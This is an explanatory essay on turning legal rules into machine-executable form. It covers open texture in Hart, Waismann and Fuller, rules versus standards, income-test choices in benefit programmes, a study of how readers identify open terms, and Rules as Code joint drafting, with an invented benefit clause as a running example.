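# Open texture and the encoding of law for machines

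## What it means to encode a law for a machine

Computational law is the field of representing legal rules in forms computers can reason with or execute. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, call this approach law-as-code and cite uses from tax preparation software to smart contracts (agreements written as programs that execute automatically). Government agencies use similar methods to assess taxes and pay benefits. All such software needs someone to first produce an encoding, a version of the legal text that a machine can apply. The encoder may be a single programmer, a team that includes lawyers, a firm under contract or, lately, a language model.

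A small invented benefit clause is enough to show what the work involves:

> A payment is due if the claimant's weekly income is below 400 and the claimant took reasonable steps to find work.

A programmer could write something like this in a minute, but doing so would settle half a dozen questions that the legislature left open.

### The layers of law behind a clause

A clause like this usually sits in a statute, a law enacted by a legislature. Legislatures rarely settle all the detail, and they leave some of it to ministers or agencies, who make what British lawyers call secondary or delegated legislation. As the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains, the parent Act determines who can make these regulations and what the regulations can do. Regulations made within those limits are law. In the United States, agencies make binding "legislative rules" in much the same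 way, under authority from Congress.

Guidance comes next. It consists of manuals, explanations and training materials in which an agency sets out how it interprets the law and plans to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), guidance generally does not bind the public or the agency, although lawyers disagree about some interpretive rules. US agencies can also issue guidance without the public comment period that legislative rules normally need, so they can write and change it quickly.

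Courts decide what all these texts mean when people disagree about them. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) traces the American version of this principle to Chief Justice John Marshall in 1803. For four decades, US courts nonetheless often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) explains that judges must now reach their own view and give an agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Software that follows the agency's manual exactly can therefore still get the law wrong.

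Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, has all these layers above a phrase much like the one in the invented clause. Under the Act, claimants who must look for work have to take "all reasonable action" to find it. Ministers then attached a number of hours to the phrase in *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*. Under regulation 95, a claimant fails the requirement unless they spent at least the expected hours on the search, minus any deductions, or the Secretary of State is satisfied that they took all reasonable action in fewer hours. Regulation 88 sets the expected hours at 35 a week unless a lesser number applies. According to the official guidance *Expected hours*, the software starts each claimant at the maximum for their group, and staff can lower it for a health condition or caring responsibilities. So a claimant whose health justifies a lower figure may start at 35 until a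 member of staff changes the setting.

### What interpreting a text involves

To interpret a statute is to work out what its words mean for a case. Clark and Connolly tell law students to start with the text and then read it against the statute's own definitions, its structure, earlier court decisions and its purpose. Judges also rely on canons of construction, which the Congressional Research Service describes as default assumptions about how Congress expresses meaning. Canons can conflict, as in Clark and Connolly's example of a statute that provides benefits to "employees, contractors, or volunteers who are injured on duty". One canon applies the injury condition only to volunteers, while another applies it to all three groups. An encoder has to choose between these readings when writing the rule, whereas a judge can wait until a claim depends on the answer.

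Even small logical words can be ambiguous. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, recount how the lawyer Layman Allen, who had argued since the 1950s for drafting statutes with symbolic logic, analysed the word "unless" in an American patent statute. "Y unless X" may mean only that Y holds when X is absent, or also that Y fails when X is present. The "if" in the invented clause has the same problem. Read strictly, the clause makes a payment due to people who meet both conditions and leaves everybody else's position open. Almost any reader will take it to exclude everybody else, and almost any encoder will write it that way, probably without noticing the choice.

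Ma and Wilson distinguish uncertainty of structure, which is often an accident of drafting, from uncertainty of meaning, which is often deliberate. A drafter who writes "reasonable", for example, usually intends the word to be loose.

### Rules and standards

In law, a rule is a test that the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as an age under 18 or an income below 400. A standard, such as reasonable care or reasonable steps, leaves a judgement to whoever decides the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice between them as a question of when the law gets its content and who pays for it. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because individuals must guess how a standard will apply to them and an adjudicator must work it out after the event. Rules also give the wrong result in some borderline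 cases, covering people they should exclude or the reverse.

Courts often fill in a standard over time, though they seldom turn it into a rule. One example comes from the part of the US Bankruptcy Code that Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn into software in *Code-ifying the Law*. Under that provision, a borrower can escape certain student debts in bankruptcy only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Most federal appeals circuits apply a three-part test. The borrower must show that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made "good faith" efforts to repay. Two circuits instead weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient. The three-part test narrows the question, but "minimal" and "good faith" are themselves standards, and which test applies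 depends on where the borrower lives.

In the invented clause, the job-search condition is a standard. Suppose a claimant sent two applications last week while nursing a sick parent. Even a complete record of the week would not settle whether that was reasonable, so someone has to decide. The encoder can have the program stop and send the file to an official, or can replace the standard with something measurable, such as a number of hours. The Universal Credit regulations do some of both, since a claimant who fails the hours test can still meet the condition if the minister so judges. A program that applied the hours test without that exception would be applying a harsher law.

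One sensible response is to encode the rules and leave the standards to people, but this assumes that the encoder can tell the two apart by looking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes this view to commentators in Australia, who think code suits prescriptive rules and want a person to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. Catala, a programming language for statutes, is designed for areas such as tax and family benefits, where *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes the law as an algorithm in disguise.

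### Choices inside the income test

Even the half of the clause that seems easy, "weekly income is below 400", can be read in more than one way. Suppose a claimant earned 390, 450, 410 and 370 before tax over the last four weeks. She qualifies on last week's pay, but not on her four-week average of 405. If tax and other deductions take 30 a week, her average take-home pay is 375, and she qualifies on that measure.

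The real rules of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, show agencies making these same choices, and making them differently:

- **Which period?** The State of Connecticut tells its staff to use the previous 30 days, or a longer period if those days are not representative.
- **Gross or net?** Under the federal regulation on eCFR's *Income and deductions* page, households with an elderly or disabled member face a test on net income. California's reporting threshold, by contrast, uses gross income.
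- **What counts?** California's list of unearned income, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces it, takes in strikers' benefits but leaves out compensation for picketing.

Courts have struggled with the gross-or-net question too. Clark and Connolly describe a Supreme Court case about the "proceeds" of crime, a word that could mean either receipts or profits. The Court chose profits because doubt in a criminal statute should favour the defendant.

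A month is not a whole number of weeks, so an agency that compares weekly pay with a monthly limit needs a conversion factor. Connecticut multiplies weekly income by 4.3. Massachusetts multiplies by 4.333, according to Mass Legal Services' *How does DTA calculate my income for each month?*, which gives the example of a worker whose gross pay over the last four weeks was $824, or $206 a week. Her monthly income is about $893 in Massachusetts and would be about $886 at Connecticut's factor. Pennsylvania moved to a four-week month, which would make her income $824. *Best Practice: SNAP and Low Income Wage Earners*, from the advocacy group FRAC, notes that officials made that change administratively. The invented clause needs the reverse conversion whenever an employer pays by the month. A salary of 1,725 a month is about 401 a week at Connecticut's factor and 398 at Massachusetts's, and the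 claimant's payment depends on which factor the encoder uses.

The source of the data also matters, since payslips, an employer's reports to the tax authority and the claimant's own declaration can differ, if only because they arrive at different times. Some of the income rules also contain standards, such as Connecticut's "representative". Under Oklahoma's *Converting to Monthly Income*, the worker counts anticipated income that the household is "reasonably certain" to receive, so an encoder who set out to encode only the rule again has to deal with the word "reasonably".

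### Three kinds of encoding

Some digital versions of a law do not change its meaning. The UK's online database of legislation uses hidden tags to mark where each part and section begins. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, judges that such tagging has minimal effect on the law, provided that the tags record structure and are not presented as giving legal meaning. A full encoding lets a machine reach a conclusion about a case, and it can take three different forms.

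**Logical rules** are statements from which a program draws conclusions. The invented clause might become:

`payment_due(c) if weekly_income(c) < 400 and reasonable_steps(c)`

Given facts about a claimant `c`, the program works out whether `payment_due` follows. The name `reasonable_steps` is only a label, with no built-in definition. An official can set it to true or false, or the encoder can define it with further rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* encodes California's food-benefit rules in this way, using a prompt that instructs a language model to convert legal clauses into logic for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together.

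**Calculation code** is the ordinary software inside an agency's system, which takes in records and returns a decision or a sum of money. Here the clause might be a line such as:

`pay = (last_4_weeks / 4 < 400) and (search_hours >= 35)`

Each gap in the law now has a value in the code, and nobody reading that line could tell that the legislature wrote "reasonable". Such code can be very large. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French income tax system as 80,000 lines in a language that the tax agency devised for itself. They say the design dates from 1990 and only the few experts who maintain the system can audit it.

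These two forms overlap. Catala builds on a logic of general cases and exceptions but compiles to ordinary code. The Dutch tax authority writes rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which each rule gives a result and its conditions, and its computers execute those rules directly. Both tools still leave choices to the person encoding the law. For example, Catala stores every length of time as a number of days, so the user must specify how many days "two years" in a statute means.

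In **natural-language encoding**, a language model is given the words of the law, or instructions based on them, along with the claimant's file, and is asked whether payment is due. Even with no apparent translation, the encoder still chooses which documents the model reads, what it should do when a fact is missing, and whether to explain "reasonable steps" or leave its meaning to the model. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found an example of the missing-fact problem in ShARC, a test set in which a model sees a policy and a person's situation. Two records had the same policy, situation and question about qualifying for a benefit, but the expected reply was "No" in one and a question about whether the person was Native American in the other. The fact that justified the "No" was in a field hidden from the model.

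### From text to running system

In France, Merigoux and colleagues found, administrative agencies always build legal software in the same order: lawyers write a specification, programmers code from it, and the agency then validates the result against test cases that lawyers wrote. With the stages before and after, and allowing for differences between countries, the usual path is this:

1. Policy officials decide what the benefit is for, legislative drafters put it into words, and the legislature enacts the statute. The invented clause now exists.
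2. Ministers or an agency make regulations. They might define income as gross pay averaged over four weeks.
3. The agency's policy staff write guidance, for instance on what evidence of a job search to accept.
4. The agency's lawyers write the specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. In France they write it in ordinary language, and it is supposed to make every interpretive choice explicit.
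5. Programmers, on the agency's staff or a contractor's, write the code. The French programmers often never look back at the statute.
6. Lawyers write test cases with known answers, and the programmers run them. Tight budgets limit how many the French lawyers write and how good they are. Escher and colleagues note that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals so as to bid lower.
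7. The agency connects the program to its data, sets the defaults and puts it to work. Caseworkers enter facts and, where the system lets them, adjust the result.
8. Claimants appeal, courts rule and legislatures amend, and somebody has to change the code to match.

In practice, the lawyers' job of writing the specification overlaps with the programmers' job of coding it. Lawyers and programmers in one French administration told Merigoux and colleagues that the specification was often too thin or ambiguous to code from, and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers clarifying it. The Rules as Code movement wants governments to produce a machine-consumable version of their rules, ideally while the text is still in draft, which would bring lawyers and programmers together much earlier. With a natural-language encoding, a page of instructions written by one person can replace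 both the specification and the code.

### The claim about interpretation and power

Suffolk LIT Lab's law school course *Representing Law as Code* explains why this work feels strange to lawyers. They train to apply law to one set of facts, but whoever codes a rule must apply it to all possible sets of facts at once. General words leave some of those cases unsettled however carefully the drafter chose them, a feature that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. A running program will still produce some result for those cases, even if it only refers them to an official.

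Diver, following Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, holds that an encoding is one interpretation of the law and should not be presented as a translation of it. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) concludes that encoding gives developers power, because code is always more specific than the provision behind it, which lets them embed their own reading of the law in what they build. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) adds that an automated decision may count as legally arbitrary if nobody justified the choice of reading behind it. Merigoux and colleagues accept that prose law leaves ambiguities and unaddressed corner cases, but they hold that some areas of law leave little room for interpretation. The disagreement is mostly over conditions like the income test, since everyone in this debate accepts that "reasonable steps" has to be interpreted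 before it can be encoded.

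## Open texture: which cases a rule's words settle and which they leave open

Before encoding a law, it helps to know which of its words will be hard to encode and why. Lawyers usually approach this through the idea of open texture, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945 in an argument about scientific statements and Hart brought into law. They meant rather different things by it, and both meanings matter to an encoder.

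### Waismann's version

Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement is meaningful only if observation could in principle show whether it is true. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, explains that Waismann used open texture to refute this theory. As *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) reconstructs the argument, we can never completely verify a statement about the physical world because our definitions of the words in it are incomplete. Those definitions are incomplete because we can never finish describing the things themselves; there is always more to learn about a chair, for example.

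*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) collects some of Waismann's examples, including a substance that reacts chemically like gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Our ordinary use of "gold" and "cat" does not settle whether the words still apply, because nobody had a reason to set their limits for such cases.

Neither word is vague in everyday use. Waismann argued that such words could become vague if something unexpected turned up, so he described open texture as something like the "possibility of vagueness". He thought most empirical concepts, though not all, had it. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises him for assuming that only definitions can draw boundaries, and for treating vagueness as fluctuation in how people use a word. Even if these criticisms are right, no definition, however long, will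 anticipate every case.

### Hart's version

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave an everyday example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the word applies, because logic cannot settle that. Logic, like software that reasons from logical rules, supplies the conclusion only once somebody has classified the object as a vehicle.

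Hart developed the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism". He argued that, apart from the nature of language, lawmakers have two handicaps. One is relative ignorance of fact, since they cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise. The other is relative indeterminacy of aim. When they banned vehicles from the park, they decided that quiet was worth excluding cars and buses, but left undecided whether it was worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because the question had not come up.

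Indeterminacy of aim is easy to overlook because an encoder who finds a gap will often ask the policy team what they meant, and the team will usually have an answer. If Hart is right, there was often no earlier intention to report, so the answer is a new policy decision. Someone with the authority to make policy should make that decision and write it down.

As Bix points out, lawmakers thinking about cars could easily have imagined skateboards or golf carts, whereas Waismann had in mind things that nobody could have imagined. Thornton blames some of the later confusion on translation. Waismann's German phrase meant "porosity of concepts", and the English "open texture" left out the word "concepts", which made it easier for lawyers to apply the phrase to rules and to law in general.

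Hart used open texture to defend a position between formalism and rule-scepticism. Formalists try to minimise or disguise the need for choice in applying rules. One way is to pick a few features of the plain case and treat them as necessary and sufficient in every later case. This makes outcomes more predictable, but it means deciding future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. Rule-sceptics hold that talk of rules is a myth and that law is simply what courts decide. Hart replied that a rule can have exceptions nobody could list in advance and still be a rule. A person who misses a promised visit because someone is dangerously ill has a good excuse, but promises still bind the rest of the time.

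He also compared courts to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final but can still be mistaken, because the scoring rule exists independently of what the scorer decides. Similarly, if nobody appeals a benefits program's output, it is final in practice but may still be wrong under the statute.

A fixed definition in code is formalist in this sense, but that is not always a fault. Hart accepts that firm rules work well where one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs everything else, and killing is his crudest example. Firm rules also work where the content hardly matters as long as everyone knows it, such as which side of the road to drive on. Filing dates seem similar, and an encoder can usually treat them as closed with little loss.

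### Whether purpose matters even in the core

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words have a core meaning that stays the same whatever the rule is for. In his example, some residents want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and others who think it ugly invoke the ban on vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order and is as much a vehicle as any car, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that the rule seems easy to apply to a noisy car only because the car would defeat any purpose we can imagine for the rule, such as quiet or safety.

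Fuller's other example was a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers this a better example because nobody can quibble about the definition of sleep. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, nods off while sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be disloyal to the law. A program that tested only whether each man was asleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

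Schauer thinks Fuller saw a real problem but explained it badly. People can understand new sentences only because words carry shared meanings from one context to another. An American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still follow much of a New Zealand statute on the subject. Fuller's own example works only because a truck is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Plain meaning also settles many cases that never reach court, as when a family arriving for a picnic in a pickup truck sees the sign and turns round.

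A rule can be uncertain in two ways. Its words may not settle whether it applies to a case, or they may be clear but lead to a result that seems unjust or silly. Schauer suggests calling the second kind legal open texture. In such cases, the US Supreme Court has sometimes followed the words and sometimes not. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), it held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. A program that encoded both statutes word for word would have matched the Court's decision in *Locke* but not in *Kirby*.

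In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could use purpose, instead of plain language, to separate a rule's core from its penumbra. Fuller made the stronger claim that any system that deserves to be called law must do so.

Fuller's objection is most useful to an encoder as a warning about words that seem clear. Anyone checking a statute for unclear words will notice "reasonable" but will probably overlook "sleep".

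### Whether a rule could settle everything

Bix reads Hart's case for judicial discretion as a policy argument about how people should apply rules, not one that rests on a theory of language. Hart did write that natural languages are "irreducibly open-textured", which seems to imply that nobody could ever write a closed rule. But he also described a workable way to remove that discretion, the formalist's fixed list of features, and rejected it because it would make the law rigid. Scholars still disagree about Bix's reading, but the chapter supports it well, because Hart says there that, even leaving language aside, we should not want a rule so detailed that it decided every case in advance.

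A programmer can define "vehicle" with three yes-or-no tests, and the program will then classify any object whose details someone enters. If language itself made closed rules impossible, one might expect attempts to encode them to fail visibly, but they do not. Hart, as Bix reads him, would accept this but object that some of the program's answers will be bad.

Schauer offers the best reply to that objection. A legal system may reasonably accept some bad results to keep judges, officials and police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think they know better. Whether it should depends on the rule, and an encoder is seldom the right person to decide.

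### Two definitions of "vehicle"

In his 1958 article, Hart gave an example of the kind of definition a careless judge might adopt. A vehicle, on this definition, is something normally used on land that can carry a person and can propel itself. Schauer cites a dictionary that instead defines a vehicle as a means of conveyance used for transporting people or goods. An encoder might write them like this:

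`vehicle_by_features(x) if used_on_land(x) and can_carry_person(x) and self_propelled(x)`

`vehicle_by_use(x) if used_to_transport(x, people) or used_to_transport(x, goods)`

| Object | By features | By use | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Banned | Banned | Nothing, on an ordinary day |
| Ambulance on a call | Banned | Banned | Whether the rule has an unwritten exception for emergencies |
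| E-scooter | Banned | Banned | Whether it is more like a motorcycle or a bicycle |
| Memorial truck | Banned | Allowed | Whether a vehicle that no longer carries anything is still a vehicle, and whether the rule was ever aimed at monuments |
| Delivery robot too small for a passenger | Allowed | Banned | Whether the rule is about noise, danger or something else |

The definitions give different results for the truck, which can carry people but no longer does, and the robot, which carries parcels but not people. Neither is obviously better. The definition by features keeps a war memorial out of the park and lets in a fleet of robots, while the definition by use does the reverse.

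Both definitions ban the ambulance, because neither has a term for emergencies. A tester who compared the two programs might well take their matching answers as confirmation. Both definitions also ban the e-scooter, but they differ on an ordinary bicycle. The definition by features allows it because it has no motor, while the definition by use bans it. Hart noted that the definition by features would also ban an electric toy car and allow an aeroplane.

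The tests inside each definition have penumbras too. A small child could probably ride on a delivery robot. The truck might stop being "self-propelled" if somebody took out the battery. A good definition reduces the doubt about what a word covers, but the words used to define it always leave some.

### Different kinds of doubt need different responses

People often use "open texture" for every kind of unclear wording. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has treated it as a synonym for vagueness, and thinks Hart's phrasing encouraged them. An encoder needs to distinguish these kinds because each requires a different response.

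A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. "Sanction" can mean to approve something or to penalise it, and the income test in the invented benefit clause could refer to gross or net pay. The encoder can list the readings and ask someone with authority to choose one. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues note in *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) that a program could also contain several readings and let the user choose.

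A vague word has a blurred boundary. If a rule requires drivers to use their lights after dark, everyone can predict arguments about dusk, so the authorities can settle them in advance, for instance by tying "dark" to the time of sunset. Alternatively, the program can decide the clear cases and refer the borderline ones to an official. Some phrases, such as the "best interests" of a child, may have no clear cases if one looks only at the words. A numerical threshold would be arbitrary there, so a person has to decide.

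Legislatures also leave words open on purpose, so that someone else can decide what they require. Hart's chapter describes two ways to do this. A legislature can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and have a regulator determine what that means, perhaps after hearing from the industry. It can also set a standard such as reasonable care and leave the courts to develop it case by case. The encoder's first job is to find out who is responsible for deciding what the word requires and whether they have done so. If they have, the encoder can use their regulations or rulings. If they haven't, an encoder who picks a number is making a decision that the legislature assigned to someone else.

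Open texture, in Waismann's strict sense, is the possibility that a word whose meaning nobody doubts today will become doubtful later. No definition can fix this, because nobody yet knows what it would need to cover. An agency that uses a program to apply a rule can let officials overrule the program and make someone responsible for updating it.

A single phrase can have several of these problems at once. "Reasonable steps to find work" leaves a judgement to officials and courts and has a blurred boundary, and new ways of looking for work will keep appearing.

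### Whether readers agree on which words are open

Guitton and colleagues tested whether people can pick out such words reliably. They use "open texture" broadly, to include ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts such as justice. The study had 26 participants, and its main test used 20 law students from Maastricht University, working in pairs. The students read parts of four European texts: the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law), a parallel directive on data in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student read just over 5,000 words, and both members of a pair read the same articles.

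They had four questions to ask about each word:

- Could it stand for more than one quantity, like "month" or "periodically"?
- Does it cover a broad range of meanings, like "appropriate behaviours"?
- Is there no agreed definition, as with "terrorism"?
- Does it express a value, like "liberty"?

If the answer to any question was yes, the student wrote the word down and rated how open it was from 1 to 5, or marked it "uncertain". The researchers then sent each student the words that only that student's partner had listed and asked which ones the student would add.

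The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa was only 0.24 when the students worked alone. It rose to 0.70 after they saw their partners' lists, although two of the ten pairs stayed below 0.5. Where partners agreed that a word was open, their ratings differed on average by a little over one point.

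The 0.24 is arguably the more important result. Working separately, two people with legal training and identical instructions marked quite different words. Agreement was always likely to rise in the second round, because the instructions asked students only about adding words. The researchers checked for careless agreement by comparing how often students cited each of the four questions in the two rounds, and the proportions barely changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but students may still have deferred to their partners.

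The amount of open texture in a law therefore depends heavily on how much agreement one requires. Partners independently agreed on 106 terms, while a list of every word that any student marked would contain 761. In the GDPR, 48% of clauses contain a term from the shorter list, and about 75% contain one from the longer list. The final list from the second round had 465 terms, and 66% of clauses across all four texts contained at least one of them. It includes "reasonable steps" but also "month", "home" and "any". These percentages may not apply to other kinds of law, such as a tax code, because the team chose texts they expected to be full of open terms.

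In an earlier stage, two other law students and two of the researchers had drawn up their own list. They flagged 60% of clauses, mostly the same ones as in the final student list (kappa of 0.75). Guitton and colleagues conclude that a small team is enough to find the clauses that need attention. This is encouraging for an agency with a limited budget, though half of the team had designed the study. Two people who agree that a word is open may also still encode it differently, which other researchers have tested separately.

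The students also ignored court decisions and other statutes, and they did not check whether a word's definition itself contained open words. Specialists doing this for a real system would have to consider those sources and check the definitions.

### Marking open terms before writing code

A small team could combine the study's method with the lessons of the older debate as follows:

1. Collect the statute's definitions, the regulations under it and the main court decisions. A word that looks open in the statute may have a settled meaning elsewhere.
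2. Have at least two people, one of whom knows this area of law, read the text separately and list every doubtful word. The study's four questions are a good prompt, but they are not designed to catch small logical words like "if" and "unless", so look for those as well.
3. Compare the lists and keep every word that either reader marked. Guitton and colleagues point out that one person's doubt might be enough to start a legal challenge.
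4. For each word, write down what kind of doubt it involves and who has the authority to resolve it. If an official definition exists, check it for further open words.
5. Invent cases. Lawyers have long used imaginary borderline cases to find out where the penumbra begins, as Fuller observed. Try each marked word on a clear yes, a clear no and several cases in between. Then look at the unmarked words and try to think of a case like the sleeping passenger, where the words plainly apply but the result defeats the point of the rule.
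6. Decide which doubtful cases the code will settle and which will go to an official. Where the code will settle them, record who chose the reading and why. Then start programming.

Reading the invented benefit clause for doubtful words would turn up "weekly", "income", "reasonable steps" and probably "if". Inventing cases can turn up others. Suppose a claimant has accepted a job that starts next Monday, so she has stopped looking. Read literally, the clause gives her nothing for this week because she took no steps to find work, even though she has done exactly what the condition is meant to encourage. Her case raises a doubt about "find", which neither reader is likely to have marked.

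No procedure of this kind can mark a case that nobody foresees. Guitton and colleagues describe a woman in Texas, 34 weeks pregnant, who was ticketed for driving in a lane reserved for cars carrying at least two people. The Supreme Court had recently overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion, and she argued that her unborn child now counted as the other passenger. Someone marking up the traffic code a few years earlier would have had little reason to mark "passenger" as doubtful, since the doubt arose from a later ruling on a different subject. More careful drafting does not solve this. Bix imagines a drafter who lists dozens of objects that might count as vehicles and writes detailed clauses to classify them. Bix concludes that the cases left over would just be stranger.

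The team therefore has to keep its list of open terms after the program is running and review it when a court ruling or a new invention changes what a word might cover. An option to refer cases to an official helps mostly with doubts that somebody anticipated, because the program can only test the facts it receives. If the park's entry form records whether an object runs on land, has a motor and can carry a person, the first delivery robot will get an ordinary "allowed", and nothing in the output will prompt anyone to review the decision.

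## Rules as Code: drafting legislation and code together

An encoder who starts work after a statute has passed can find its open terms but cannot change them. Under Rules as Code, encoding starts earlier, while drafters can still revise the wording and the legislature can still reject it. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper from the OECD's public-sector innovation team, describes the approach as governments creating an official, machine-consumable version of some of their rules alongside the ordinary text. Germany and Austria call the same idea Law as Code.

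### How a joint drafting team works

Programmers normally start work only after politicians have adopted the legislation, and as Mohun and Roberts point out, the businesses it affects often write their own code. Each company that sells payroll software, for example, has to read the employment statutes and program its own version of the holiday pay rules. If two companies read a clause differently, two workers with the same entitlement can get different amounts.

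In a Rules as Code project, policy staff, drafters and programmers work on the text and the code together. The easiest account of the method to follow is *The Distilled Principles of Rules as Code (RaC)*, a short 2021 article by Pim Willemstein, who worked on New Zealand's Better Rules initiative, and Ronald Ross, who helped develop the techniques behind it. The team begins with a concept model, an agreed vocabulary of the things the rule is about and how they relate. It then models the decisions, writes the rule in both ordinary language and code, and runs automated test cases. When a test gives a strange answer, the fault may be in the code or the text. If it is in the text, the team redrafts it.

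Suppose such a team gets hold of the invented benefit clause before the legislature votes on it. The clause pays claimants whose weekly income is below 400 and who took reasonable steps to find work. The work might go like this:

1. **Concept model.** The team has to say what "weekly income" is. Policy staff want gross pay, and somebody suggests adding up the payments a claimant received in the last 28 days and dividing by four.
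2. **Decision logic.** The team draws the clause as a tree. One branch leads to the income calculation and the other to a question for an official. The tree also needs an outcome for people who fail, so the drafter notices that "if" should be "if, and only if".
3. **Text and code.** The drafter adds the definition of income to the clause while the programmer codes it.
4. **Tests.** The team makes up some claimants, agrees what each of them ought to get, and runs the program.

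One of these claimants earns 1,650 a month, paid on the first. That is 19,800 a year, or about 381 a week, so she should qualify. If she claims on 15 March, the program finds one payment in the last 28 days, divides it by four and refuses her for earning 412.50 a week. If she claims on 31 March, it finds no payments and calculates her income as zero. On that date it would also pay an executive who earns 20,000 a month. The programmer coded the definition correctly, so the definition has to change.

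The team also tests the claimant who has stopped looking for work because she starts a job next Monday. The policy staff agree that they would want to pay her, so the drafter tries again:

> (1) A payment is due for a week if, and only if, the claimant's weekly income is below 400 and the claimant either took reasonable steps that week to find work or has accepted a job that starts within four weeks.
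>
> (2) Weekly income is average gross pay over the last four weeks. Monthly pay counts, for each week, as twelve fifty-seconds of the monthly amount.

The main line of code becomes:

`payment_due = weekly_income < 400 and (official_accepts_search or job_starts_within_28_days)`

The legislature can now vote on the four-week limit, the use of gross pay and the conversion factor. If the programmers had started after the statute was drafted, one of them might have chosen all three. Hart thought that lawmakers often have no settled aim for cases they have not considered. Joint drafting shows them some of those cases while they can still decide them, which would improve the statute even if nobody ever ran the code.

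The new clause still has gaps. If an employer makes a job offer conditional on references, for instance, it is unclear whether a claimant who agrees to it has "accepted a job". The tests also cover only the claimants the team thought of. A drafter who works beside a programmer will probably feel some pressure to replace "reasonable steps" with a number of hours, because a number is easier to code and test. If the legislature wants a standard, the team should accept "ask an official" as the final logic for that step.

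Rulemapping, a method that the German government is trying out, starts with a model of the rules. *Drag-and-Drop Law*, from SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, describes it as turning rules into digital maps that computers can read and apply directly. *Law as Code* (Schmid, 2026), a slide deck from the federal digital ministry, shows each legal condition as a box with its own sub-conditions and exceptions. Whoever draws the map must join the boxes with "and", "and/or" or an exclusive "or", which catches one common ambiguity immediately. Stephan Breidenbach, one of the method's developers, goes further in slides for EDV-Gerichtstag (2024), a German conference on law and computing. He generates the caseworker's input form from the map and tests the rule before writing the text of the law. Text and code should match closely if drafters work in that order, though they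 may find it harder to write a provision that does not fit into boxes.

### Better Rules and the OECD paper

Better Rules published its discovery report in 2018, and Mohun and Roberts credit its team with coining the phrase "Rules as Code". Willemstein and Ross say that the usual way of making rules often produces logic that is not robust, so designers struggle to build good digital services on it. Much of their advice is about preventing misunderstandings between people who use the same words differently, so they consider the concept model essential. They also want each coded rule to stay tied to its text for as long as the rule exists, so that nobody amends one without the other.

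That is harder than it sounds, because an agency will often need old versions of the rules too. If an official decides in June whether a claimant was entitled to a payment in March, the program has to apply the March rules. The design for controlling AI agents in *Law at the Speed of AI* would apply legislation as it stood at the time of each act.

Willemstein and Ross call the benefits of Rules as Code clear-cut, but they helped create the method and don't compare laws drafted with and without it. They assume their central claim, that people write better rules when they draft text and code together. The claim is plausible, and the March salary example shows how it could be true, but a careful drafter might have found that mistake without code by checking a calendar. News.at's *Law as Code* (2026) reports that New Zealand has applied the approach to SmartStart, a platform where parents deal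 with family benefits.

Mohun and Roberts are more cautious. They expect that governments could model the effects of a policy before adopting it, and deliver services sooner because the code would be ready when the rule takes effect. Businesses could use the government's code instead of writing their own, which would reduce their costs and make the rules apply more consistently. In 2020, however, they knew of no government that had embedded the approach on a large scale. They also listed basic unanswered questions, including what legal status the code should have, who should govern its versions and how to find and correct its errors.

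### The legal status of the code

The consultation draft of *Cracking the Code* proposed an "authoritative" coded version of the rules, but the published paper proposes an "official" one. The change in wording matters if the code and the text disagree.

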